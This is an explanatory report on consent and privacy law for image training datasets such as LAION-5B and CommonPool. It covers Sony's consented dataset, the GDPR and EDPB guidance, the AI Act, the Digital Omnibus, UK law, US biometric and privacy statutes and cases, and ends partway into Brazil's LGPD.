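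Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. Higher pay could make it harder to refuse, particularly because more than 70 per cent of the images came from lower-middle-income countries. But people whose pictures are scraped into datasets get nothing.

Participants can withdraw at any time, wherever they live, and keep their payment. The team then removes their pictures from the published set, though not from copies already downloaded, and tries to replace them with similar ones.

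Bystanders had not signed consent forms, so the team removed them from the images, along with number plates and identity documents. A version of Stable Diffusion filled the gaps with invented background, and people checked the results. About 10 per cent of the images needed some content removed. Stable Diffusion was itself trained partly on images in LAION-5B of people who had not consented.

The participants' own pictures dated back as far as 2011, so an old photograph can enter a dataset with proper consent if someone can find the person and ask.

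Xiang and colleagues had trouble establishing consent even with paid participants and signed forms. They collected 28,703 images and discarded 5,855, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. They removed another 3,848 because someone might have submitted pictures of other people, including images found online. They then investigated 400 of the remaining participants more closely, found pictures of 14 of them online, and removed those people too. They suspect that decent pay attracted some of the fraud.

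The images cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 per image collected. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000, so each published image cost roughly $74. These figures exclude the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project, at least part-time, over two to three years.

Training sets are far larger. At $10.75 an image, the 400 million pictures behind CLIP would cost $4.3 billion, and the 5.85 billion in LAION-5B about $63 billion. Consent would cost less than these sums, since many of the pictures contain no people and later projects could reuse Sony's forms and methods. A separate project that photographed objects paid only $1.08 an image. But the researchers say nobody yet knows how to collect pictures this way at the scale needed for training. The pictures are also less varied than scraped ones, with people mostly standing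 near the middle of the frame.

### Licensed photo archives

Instead of scraping millions of pictures, a developer can license them from a stock photo agency. The agency has contracts with its photographers, and for pictures sold for advertising it normally also requires a model release, which the person shown signs to permit the use of their likeness. This signed permission is better than anything that comes with a web-scraped set.

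The releases people signed may not mention AI. Someone who signed a model release in 2012 might have allowed the picture to be used in any medium and for nearly any purpose, while expecting it to appear in brochures and on billboards. Such wording may well be enough under contract law, but it falls short of informed and specific consent. News photographs usually come without a release, since agencies license them for reporting rather than advertising. Xiang and colleagues write that datasets of licensed images often lack informed consent and compensation, much as scraped datasets do.

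Withdrawing consent is also harder, because people who sell their pictures don't typically get the right to change their minds that Sony gave its participants. Unlike a web scraper, an agency could contact the people whose model releases it holds and ask them about AI training, but it would have to give up the pictures of those who refuse or don't reply.

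## What does European law require?

The people in LAION-5B and CommonPool never consented, so a developer who uses such a dataset in Europe needs another legal ground. Four of the GDPR's five other grounds, such as performing a contract or obeying a legal duty, rarely fit a company that trains on photographs of strangers. The fifth, legitimate interest, may be enough for an ordinary wedding picture but is not enough on its own for special category data.

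### Whom the GDPR binds

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Curators and developers can both be controllers. Under Article 3, the law applies to any controller with an office or similar base in the EU if the processing is part of that base's activities, wherever the controller's computers are. It clearly covers LAION, a German association.

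The law also applies to controllers outside the EU if they use the data of people in the EU to offer them goods or services, or to monitor their behaviour there. People's nationality is irrelevant, so this rule protects a Brazilian tourist in Lisbon but not a French citizen living in Chicago.

Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to police forces, copied billions of pictures of faces from the web. It argued that it fell outside Article 3 because it had no premises or customers in the EU. The Italian, Greek and French regulators disagreed and fined it €20 million each in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They regarded its searchable records of people as monitoring, which Article 3 covers.

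That argument is weaker against a foreign developer that scrapes the wedding picture once to train an image generator, because the developer isn't monitoring anyone. If it sells the generator to Europeans, a regulator could argue instead that the training relates to that service. An American university team that publishes a free dataset may be outside the GDPR altogether. But a European company that downloads the dataset becomes a controller, whether or not the GDPR covers the team.

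### What kind of data a photograph is

The wedding guest's recognisable face makes the picture personal data, even if the developer has no wish to identify anyone. Whether a person is identifiable depends partly on the cost and time needed to identify them. In *Ryneš* (2014), a case about a home security camera, the EU's Court of Justice held that a recorded image of a person is personal data if they can be identified from it. Public face search engines have since made identification much easier. The GDPR does not protect the dead, although national laws may.

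Under Recital 51, one of the GDPR's explanatory passages, a picture becomes biometric data only through processing such as face recognition. Face detection does not qualify. The numbers that a CLIP-type model computes for a whole picture can carry some information about who is in it, but they probably aren't biometric data when a developer uses them to match pictures with captions, because the developer isn't trying to identify anyone.

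A photograph can still be special category data because of what it reveals, and the Court of Justice has interpreted "revealing" broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' published declarations of interests, it held that a partner's name was enough to bring a declaration under the stricter rules, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, it added that these rules apply even if the information is wrong and the company was not looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and other data together as one set, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition.

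Taken literally, this would make it very hard to train lawfully on any large image set. Photographs show headscarves, wheelchairs and same-sex couples, and no curator can remove every picture from which somebody might infer a religion or an illness. The court's wording gives little support to developers' usual answer, which is that a picture is sensitive only if someone uses it to draw the inference. Some of the material that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool is health data on any reading, such as a caption that gives a hospitalised child's name and diagnosis.

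### Sensitive data that is already public

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless one of its exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't among them. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers scientific research, but only on the basis of an EU or national law with suitable safeguards. LAION and the DataComp team intended their datasets for research, but that alone doesn't let a company use the research exception to train a commercial product.

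Developers who scrape the web therefore look to the exception for data "manifestly made public by the data subject", which requires that the person made the data public themselves. If the wedding picture shows the guest in a wheelchair, the photographer made that public, not the guest. The same is true when a newspaper reports someone's illness or a friend tags them at a Pride march. It is doubtful that publication by a parent qualifies, because the exception has no provision for publishing on someone else's behalf.

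People who post pictures of themselves have not always made them manifestly public. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice required a clear choice to show the data to an unlimited number of people. Someone who shares a picture with friends, or who never changed a setting that was public by default, may not have made that choice. Even when the exception for manifestly public data applies, it lifts only the ban on processing special categories of data, so the developer still needs a legal ground such as legitimate interest.

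### The legitimate interest test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how the test applies to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Irish regulator had asked for the opinion because the national regulators had no common position. The opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

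A developer must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. One example in the opinion is building a chatbot to assist users. Commercial interests can qualify, so few developers will fail at this step, but a possible future use for the pictures is too speculative.

The developer must then show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same thing. Regulators look closely at how much personal data the developer uses. Blurring faces can therefore help a developer meet this test. If a model learns to recognise furniture just as well from pictures with blurred faces, the developer has no good reason to keep the faces clear. A developer of a portrait generator has a better argument for keeping them clear.

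Finally, the developer weighs its interest against those of the people pictured. The EDPB asks what they could reasonably expect, given where the data came from, the site's privacy settings, their relationship with the developer and whether they know that the data is online. On nearly all of these points, the wedding guest has little reason to expect the picture to be used for training, having no connection with the developer and perhaps no idea that the portfolio exists. However, a single unremarkable picture among billions may do the guest little harm.

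If the balancing test goes against the developer, extra safeguards can change the outcome. For scraping, the opinion suggests leaving out risky kinds of site, respecting websites' objections and keeping a list of people who have opted out. Measures that the GDPR already requires, such as basic security, do not count as extra safeguards.

One of those existing duties requires a developer to tell people when it has obtained their data from another source. Developers don't have to notify each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, which is likely with billions of pictures. They must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information, but the guest would have to come across that notice to learn from it.

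The opinion leaves special category data aside, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between Article 9 and web-scale training. A developer could pass every step of the test and still violate Article 9 by using the hospital picture.

### When the model itself holds personal data

According to the EDPB, the GDPR can still apply to a model after training ends, although developers often argue that it doesn't because a trained model contains only numbers. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set and that ordinary queries could produce such data, even unintentionally. Regulators decide case by case, using the developer's documentation, which can include what the developer did to limit personal data before training and how well the model resisted attempts to extract it.

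An image generator that can reproduce a training photograph of the guest would probably fail. A classifier that outputs only "dog" or "lorry" is much more likely to pass, though attackers can sometimes extract information from classifiers too.

The answer also determines what happens if the training was unlawful. Suppose the developer had no valid ground for using the wedding picture:

- If the model still holds personal data and the same developer runs it, regulators judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too.
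- If another company deploys that model, it should have checked that the developer did not build it unlawfully. The check should cover the source of the data and any finding against the developer by a court or regulator, and be more thorough when the risks are higher.
- If the developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect that use.

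The last of these rules favours developers, because one who trained a model unlawfully could still benefit from the model by showing that no personal data remains in it. Regulators can still punish the breach with fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the opinion, they can also order the developer to erase the unlawfully used data or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model.

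### Meta's training on public posts

Meta provided the first big test of these ideas. It postponed its AI training plans in 2024 after the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, raised concerns. In April 2025 it announced it would start training on public Facebook and Instagram data on 27 May. By then it had added a right to object and technical measures to make people harder to identify, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The plan covered only adult users, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

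A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop Meta from training its AI models on users' public posts. It argued, among other things, that Meta had not demonstrated a legitimate interest, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It accepted that Meta had no equally effective but less intrusive way to train its models, and gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public and that users could object or make them private.

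The judges held that users who put special category data on a public profile had manifestly made it public themselves. Meta could not rely on that exception for people who appeared in somebody else's post, because they had not made the data public. For these people, the judges relied on a Court of Justice ruling that the prohibition on processing such data applies to a search engine's results mainly when the person concerned asks for removal. They held that the prohibition would similarly affect Meta's training only once such a person objected.

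This solves Meta's problem, but the analogy is debatable. A search engine can remove a link the next day, whereas a photograph used in training has already influenced the model. People also can't object to the use of a picture they don't know about. Meta's privacy notice said it might still use information about people who had objected, or who had no account, if they appeared in an image someone else shared.

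The regulators did not stop Meta either. The DPC decided against formal measures and said it would monitor the training, according to facultas (2025), an Austrian legal publisher. The Hamburg regulator did not impose a ban, but accounts of its position differ. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) cites press reports that the regulator had opened urgent proceedings to ban training on Germans' data for at least three months, while facultas says the regulator told the Cologne court that the plan was legally unobjectionable.

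The Cologne judgment is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025). But it came from a preliminary review in expedited proceedings (Digital Policy Alert, *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*), and another court could decide differently after a full trial. The judgment also supports web scrapers less than it supports Meta, which could notify its users directly and give them an objection form. LAION had no such relationship with the people in its pictures.

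### The Irish regulator's advice to developers

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the views of the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) matter well beyond the country. In September 2026 the DPC published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. The DPC dealt with about 180 products in that time, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Companies take part voluntarily, usually before launch, and the DPC recommends changes. It keeps this work separate from its formal inquiries.

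The report has separate chapters on data minimisation, the right to object and children, all of which matter for image sets. Minimisation means using only personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. This gives developers a reason to remove coordinates from Exif data and names from captions before training, unless the model needs them.

Under Article 21, people can object to processing based on legitimate interest, but only for reasons relating to their own situation. The developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A developer can offer more, such as an opt-out that requires no reasons. If the images were scraped, the developer may have trouble finding the objector's pictures, and searching for them by face would mean processing biometric data.

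The GDPR gives children's interests particular weight in the balancing test, and the Data Protection Commission repeats this in its definition of a legitimate interest assessment. An age limit on accounts, like Meta's, doesn't keep pictures of children that parents post out of the training data.

### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. "Untargeted" means gathering as many faces as possible rather than looking for a particular person. The ban concerns face recognition databases, though it may sound as if it covers most image training sets. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

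The ban is aimed at services like Clearview's, in which a user submits a face and gets back other pictures of the same person. LAION-5B and CommonPool contain vast numbers of faces, but their purpose is to teach models how pictures and words relate. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban does not cover a system that collects faces to train a generator of fictitious people, because this does not identify anyone real. The guidelines also exclude scraping that involves no AI system, which could be a sizeable gap because an ordinary script can copy pictures. If somebody used AI to extract the faces from CommonPool and make them searchable, the ban might well apply to that person, but not to the pool's curators.

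Critics say that even this narrow ban has little practical effect. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act. The GDPR fines against Clearview are also a discouraging precedent. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that it had ignored the regulators. An authority can do little about a foreign company with no assets or staff in Europe, whichever law it uses.

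### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering whether to make AI training easier under the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Its changes to the AI Act's deadlines are already in force, but those to the GDPR are not. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), the Commission said it wanted to cut compliance costs without weakening protection, and many governments complained that there was no impact assessment.

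The Council, which represents the member states, changed its position on the AI provisions. Its April 2026 draft rejected the new rule on legitimate interest, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, although the EU's data protection authorities had been willing to accept such a rule with safeguards. Ireland brought the rule back after taking over the Council presidency in July, and the member states agreed on their position on 21 October. The table compares this position, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes it, with the current law and the Commission's proposal.

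| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the ground of legitimate interest | Possible after balancing, but disputed | Stated expressly in Article 88c | Stated expressly in Article 88bis |
| Right to object to training | For reasons relating to the person's situation | Unconditional | As today |
| Leftover special category data | No specific exception | Allowed if the developer tried to avoid it; remove it when found | Allowed if incidental; delete it when found |
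| If removal is too difficult | No specific rule | If the effort is disproportionate, keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties | If deletion is technically impossible, keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties |
| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrowed | Unchanged, with a new rule on pseudonymised data |

The exception for special category data has survived in the Council, in a form that KIberblick calls narrow. It would cover a developer who scrapes the web and collects medical photographs by accident, like the picture of the child in hospital, but not one who collects them deliberately. On KIberblick's account, the Council would excuse a developer from deleting the data it finds only when deletion is technically impossible. This is stricter than the Commission's test of disproportionate effort, since almost anything can be deleted from a training set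 with enough effort, though deleting it from a finished model may not be possible.

Developers have to delete sensitive data only once they find it, which could reward those who don't look. A careless developer may find nothing to remove, even where thorough checks of captions and images would reveal thousands of items. Whether carelessness is rewarded will depend largely on how hard regulators expect developers to search.

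The new rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names, could matter to companies that buy training sets. Such data would not be personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it, but would become personal again if passed to someone who can. Whether a photograph with a blurred face would qualify depends on how easily someone could still recognise the person.

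Supporters see legal certainty as the main benefit, because developers already rely on legitimate interest and the new article would confirm that they may. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne as saying that the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Aura Salla, a centre-right member of the European Parliament and one of its two lead negotiators, believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). The industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the Commission's proposal in *Digital omnibus* (2026) but considered it largely an administrative clean-up.

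The group noyb leads the opposition. In its *AI* (2026), founder Max Schrems calls the Council text a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that using personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful almost automatically, even when the data is decades old or concerns people who have never been customers of an AI company. It dismisses the text's safeguards as existing duties and expects the main winners to be American companies that hold the most data about Europeans. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), teachers' unions object to the use of students' and teachers' data.

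The two sides disagree most about whether the balancing test would still apply. noyb says that companies' interests would generally prevail over people's rights. KIberblick says that the test remains because the new article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interest, which includes balancing. This reading seems closer to the wording as reported, so the guest could still argue that the developer's interest should give way. But noyb has a point about the practical effect, because a regulator or judge would find it harder to rule against AI training in general once the law names it as a legitimate interest. People would also lose the unconditional right to object that the Commission had offered them.

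Some governments also objected. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify the use of real data, and Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out one technology, according to Ströbele Romero. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. Germany had pushed for broader exemptions from the GDPR, so its vote was not a call for stricter privacy rules. Its criticisms included weak protection of trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment.

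None of this is law yet. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a common text with the Council. Its negotiators disagree widely. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat who shares the lead with Salla, says she will not compromise on data protection, and the two have more than 1,500 amendments to work through, according to Ströbele Romero. Until the law changes, developers must comply with the current GDPR, which has no exception for sensitive pictures collected by accident.

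### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the definitions and the legitimate interest test are much the same. Its regulator concluded in December 2024 that legitimate interest was the only ground available for training generative models on scraped personal data, and that developers still had to pass the test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made some rules more flexible, for example by confirming that commercial work can count as scientific research. It also listed interests that need no balancing, such as preventing crime, but AI training is not among them. The EU's AI Act does not apply in the UK, which has no equivalent ban on scraping faces. The Digital Omnibus would not change British law either. The British regulator, like those in the EU, pursued Clearview, and in October 2025 a tribunal confirmed that UK data protection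 law could apply to the company even though it was based abroad and sold its service to foreign police forces.

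## What do the laws of the United States require?

The United States has no general privacy statute like the GDPR, so a developer doesn't normally need a legal ground before copying a stranger's photograph. The limits come from narrower laws, most of them passed by individual states. Whether one applies depends on where the events took place and what the company does with the face. Under Illinois's biometric law, for example, a company may store the wedding picture freely but may need the guest's written consent to measure their face. At the federal level, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, as it did with OkCupid, and enforces a rule on data collected from children under 13.

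### Illinois and the scanned face

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. The definitions, in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, cover a "scan of hand or face geometry" and expressly exclude photographs. BIPA also protects information based on such a scan and used to identify someone.

Before a private company obtains either kind of data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not profit from the data. A photographer's open licence meets none of these requirements. People can sue even if they have lost no money, and BIPA is by far the most litigated biometric law in the country.

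Damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) are $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional one, according to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*. Before the legislature amended the law in August 2024, damages could be much higher because the Illinois Supreme Court had counted every scan as a separate violation. A company that negligently measured one person's face in 20 pictures risked paying $20,000 then, but would risk $1,000 now. On 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois held that the amendment also applies to lawsuits that were already pending when it took effect, according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. A company that negligently measured the faces of 100,000 Illinois residents in a web-scale dataset could still owe $100 million.

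Companies have argued that because the law excludes photographs, it must also exclude measurements taken from them. Judges have repeatedly rejected this argument. In a 2017 case against Google, Judge Edmond Chang thought legislators were unlikely to have meant to limit how a measurement is taken, since advances in technology were the reason for the law, Courthouse News reported. IBM made the same argument in the suit over Diversity in Faces, its set of Flickr portraits with facial measurements, and the judge found it unpersuasive, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

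### Does work outside Illinois count?

The plaintiffs in the Diversity in Faces suits, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, lived in Illinois and had posted thousands of pictures on Flickr. At least 61 of Vance's and 24 of Janecyk's were in the dataset. Some showed the plaintiffs themselves, but many of Janecyk's showed strangers on the streets of Chicago.

In *Vance v. Microsoft* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described how little Microsoft had done with the dataset. Two people downloaded it in February 2019. One was a contractor in Washington state who was testing face recognition software, and the other was an intern in New York who was studying how people use such software. Both looked at some of the pictures and found them unsuitable, and neither was interested in IBM's face measurements.

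BIPA does not apply outside Illinois, because an Illinois statute does so only if its text clearly provides for it. The plaintiffs therefore had to show that the events behind their claim happened "primarily and substantially in Illinois". They argued that they lived there, had taken and uploaded their pictures there, and were harmed there. They also argued that Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments of the dataset in a Chicago data centre.

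Judge James Robart ruled for Microsoft. He held that the relevant part of BIPA regulates obtaining data, not storing it, and that any link between Microsoft's conduct and Illinois was too slight. He distinguished an earlier case against Facebook, which had scanned pictures that people in Illinois uploaded to its service. Microsoft had no dealings with the plaintiffs, and other organisations had collected the pictures and measured the faces. He ruled for Amazon the same day, according to Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*.

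In 2024, a California judge dismissed the complaint in the Google case because the allegations, even if true, would not show a violation in Illinois, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google In Battle Over Faceprint Database*. Courts generally want evidence of where the events happened before they rule on this issue, and only one earlier BIPA class action had failed on this ground at such an early stage, according to Biometric Update's *Google's BIPA extraterritoriality dismissal provides key lessons*.

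These rulings help companies that download a finished dataset outside Illinois, but they are less reassuring for whoever measures the faces. IBM measured faces on its own computers in New York, so it might well have won on the same ground, but the judge considered the argument premature in 2020 and the parties ended the case before the court ruled on it.

Microsoft also argued that BIPA could not impose "onerous research and notice requirements" on organisations that acquire public photographs of unknown people, as Law Street Media's *Microsoft Seeks Summary Judgment in IBM Database BIPA Suit* reports. Robart did not need to decide that argument, so a developer based in Chicago can't rely on his ruling.

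### Measurements that identify nobody

A second line of cases concerns what the measurements can be used for. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but his friends uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software turned each face into a "face signature", a string of numbers, to check whether it matched a user. The trial judge ruled that BIPA does not protect people who don't use the service, because Facebook could not get consent from "every stranger whose face happened to be caught on camera", according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (June 2024)* (2024).

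The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, holding that BIPA protects everyone whose biometric data a company holds. Zellmer still lost because, on the evidence in the case, Meta's face signatures could not identify anyone and so were not biometric identifiers. The wedding guest could therefore bring a claim without having any relationship with the developer, but the developer's measurements must be capable of identifying people.

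*Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the judges for confusing data that identifies a person with data that can be used to identify one. Much biometric data identifies a person only when someone compares it with other data, so the ruling could undermine many BIPA claims. This objection is fair, since even a fingerprint is anonymous until someone finds a match. But the judges tied their conclusion to the evidence before them, and a court could decide differently about a company whose measurements were easier to match with names.

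Other courts have asked whether the data identifies anyone. In June 2024 an Illinois federal judge dismissed a suit against X, which had used software to turn images into hashes and look for nudity. The plaintiff had not alleged that the hashes identified the people shown, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*.

Two cases from 2026 concern event photographs. In April, a judge dismissed a claim against Northwestern University and its photography contractor because the plaintiff had not adequately alleged that their photo-sharing platform collected biometric data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026). In February, another judge let students sue the graduation photographer GradImages as a group over its alleged use of face recognition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biometric Privacy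 Case Against GradImages to Proceed as Class* (2026). That decision doesn't settle whether the company broke the law.

For training sets, the risk under BIPA therefore depends on how the developer processes the images. A developer who only detects faces, or who uses a CLIP-type model to match pictures with captions, has a good defence under *Zellmer*. Developers of face recognition are most at risk, because their software measures faces to tell people apart.

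It is less clear how the law applies to image generators. Users of Lensa, an app that makes portraits from selfies, allege that its maker extracted their face geometry and trained a model on it, according to Knowing Machines' *Flora v. Prisma Labs*. But if a generator learns from whole pictures and no separate step measures the faces, it isn't obvious what would count as the "scan". The Diversity in Faces rulings don't resolve this, because IBM had measured the faces and the companies that won had not trained on them.

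### Texas since January 2026

Texas also requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing a "record of hand or face geometry" for a commercial purpose, though the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over Facebook's photo-tagging feature.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* amended this law from 1 January 2026. An image being online does not by itself amount to consent "unless the image or other media was made publicly available by the individual" it shows. The guest therefore hasn't consented just because the photographer put the picture in an online portfolio. The law firm Alston & Bird infers that companies no longer need to ask for consent from people who posted the picture of themselves.

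The other change helps developers by exempting the "training, processing, or storage of biometric identifiers" involved in developing AI, unless "a system is used or deployed" to identify a particular person. If a company captures face measurements for training and later uses them for another commercial purpose, the rules on keeping and destroying such data apply again, along with the penalties.

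The exemption is much broader than the protection. A company that builds an image generator can measure the guest's face without consent, no matter who posted the picture, while a company that builds a face search engine needs consent. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a general-purpose model that its developer never meant for identification but that a customer uses to identify people. The exemption ends when "a system is used" in that way, and the text does not specify by whom, so the developer could lose the exemption because of what the customer does.

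### Publicly available information in California and Oregon

California and Oregon have broader privacy laws that cover personal data in general, including ordinary photographs and captions. California's applies to businesses that have annual revenue above about $25 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 Californians or households in certain ways, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Oregon's applies mainly to organisations that handle the data of 100,000 residents, and since July 2025 it has covered many non-profits. A developer that trains on billions of web pictures could easily reach Oregon's threshold without knowing which of the people pictured live in Oregon.

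Both laws exempt publicly available information, a narrower category than everything people can view online. According to Hong and colleagues, it includes government records, widely distributed media, and information that a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. California's definition also includes information shared by someone the person disclosed it to, if the person did not restrict it to a specific audience. But it excludes biometric information that a business collects about people without their knowledge.

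The wedding picture does not fit this exemption well. The guest did not make it public, and a photographer's portfolio is not much like a newspaper or a broadcast, although a developer could argue that anything on the open web is widely distributed. In California, the developer could also argue that the guest "disclosed" their appearance to the photographer by dancing in front of the camera and set no limits on who could see it. That seems a strained way to describe being photographed at a party, but the wording does not rule it out. The guest has the better argument in both states, and a clearer one in Oregon.

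However, a developer could plausibly claim the exemption for the photograph in a newspaper's report on a queer event. The caption reveals something sensitive, but the student named in the report had given the interview and supplied the picture.

Even when the exemption doesn't apply, California law gives the guest little help. Businesses generally don't need consent to collect personal data. They must describe the data in a privacy notice and delete it on request, but these duties help only if the guest knows which company has the picture. California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, but the guest can't learn from a summary whether one picture is included. Oregon is stricter, requiring advance consent for sensitive data, such as data about religion, health or precise location, or any data about a known child under 13. Both states leave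 enforcement of these rules almost entirely to public authorities.

### Is the exemption a loophole?

Hong and colleagues argue that CommonPool as a whole can't qualify as publicly available. A company needs a reasonable basis for believing that people made their data public, and a crawler copying billions of items doesn't check who posted a picture or for whom. About 0.4 per cent of CommonPool, or an estimated 50 million entries, comes from a single website that now shows a login page, though nobody can tell whether that page was already there when the curators copied the pictures.

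They worry that companies will claim the exemption anyway and that regulators will accept it, leaving most people in scraped datasets unprotected. They urge state attorneys general to sue prominent users of CommonPool. They also propose a new definition of public data that would exclude scraped data unless the developer could show that the person knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse and that the website's terms permitted scraping. Under it, children's data and biometric data would never count as public.

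The argument is persuasive for the résumés and leaked identity documents, but it goes too far when applied to the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues accept that some news pictures and public posts probably qualify, and a company could try to sort these from the rest. They also maintain that Oregon requires consent for children's data whatever its source. That is doubtful under the current wording, because the consent rule covers only personal data, and Oregon's law excludes publicly available information from personal data. Their proposed definition would close this gap.

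The main objection to such a reform is based on free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects people who gather and use lawfully public information, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Many search engines, web archives and researchers would also be unable to follow a rule that required proof of each person's intentions. Even the audit of CommonPool depended on downloading about 10 million scraped pictures. And if a website's terms decided who could copy public pages, large platforms could use the data for their own models and stop everyone else from copying it.

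According to the ACLU of Illinois, which helped bring the suit, an Illinois court refused to dismiss a BIPA case against Clearview despite the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its face search engine. So free speech does not give companies a general right to measure faces. A state would find it harder to justify restricting the copying of photographs, because a captioned photograph conveys information to people, while a faceprint is a string of numbers for a computer to match. A reform limited to commercial training on sensitive data or pictures of children would be easier to defend than one covering everything a scraper collects.

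### Children under 13

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the FTC's rule under it apply to operators of websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and to other operators who know they are collecting data from a child of that age. These operators must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information. Personal information includes photographs of the child, and an amended rule, which companies had to follow in full by April 2026, added biometric identifiers such as faceprints. The FTC also explained that an operator needs separate parental consent to give children's data to another company for training AI.

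Under COPPA, a children's app therefore can't sell its users' pictures to a developer based on a general consent form. But COPPA covers data collected online from children, and most pictures of children in scraped datasets came from someone else. When a crawler copies a birthday picture from a parent's blog, or a child's picture from a school's website or a news report, nobody has collected data from the child.

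Hong and colleagues traced 315 CommonPool samples to sites certified under COPPA schemes, but even these samples don't show that the curators broke the COPPA rule. The rule binds the operators of those sites, and a curator who copies a public page is probably not an operator.

Families can't sue under COPPA, which only the FTC and state authorities enforce, but they may have a claim under state law. In a suit against Meta, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that COPPA does not displace BIPA, MLex reported. A child in Illinois can therefore bring a claim over a face scan if the scan meets BIPA's other conditions.

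## How do the rules differ in Asia, Latin America, Australia and Canada?

Brazil, China, South Korea, Japan, India, Australia and Canada each have general privacy legislation, and several of them drew on the GDPR. None exempts every photograph on the open web, but they treat the wedding picture quite differently, mainly in whether a public photograph is exempt, whether a face gets special protection, and whether a developer can train without consent. South Korea and Japan passed amendments in 2026 that have not yet taken effect, and India's government has scheduled most of its privacy act to apply only from May 2027.

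### Brazil

Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, has applied since 2020 and protects photographs even when they are online. If people have manifestly made their own data public, a company can use it without consent, but must still respect their rights and the law's general principles. For other publicly accessible data, such as a wedding picture posted by someone else, the company must consider why it was published. The company can rely on legitimate interest for ordinary personal data but not for sensitive data, which includes biometric data linked to a person.

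The national regulator, the ANPD, applied these rules to Meta on 2 July 2024. It suspended the part of Meta's new privacy policy that covered generative AI and ordered the company to stop training on personal data from any of its products, including data about people who did not use them. Meta risked a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz (2024).

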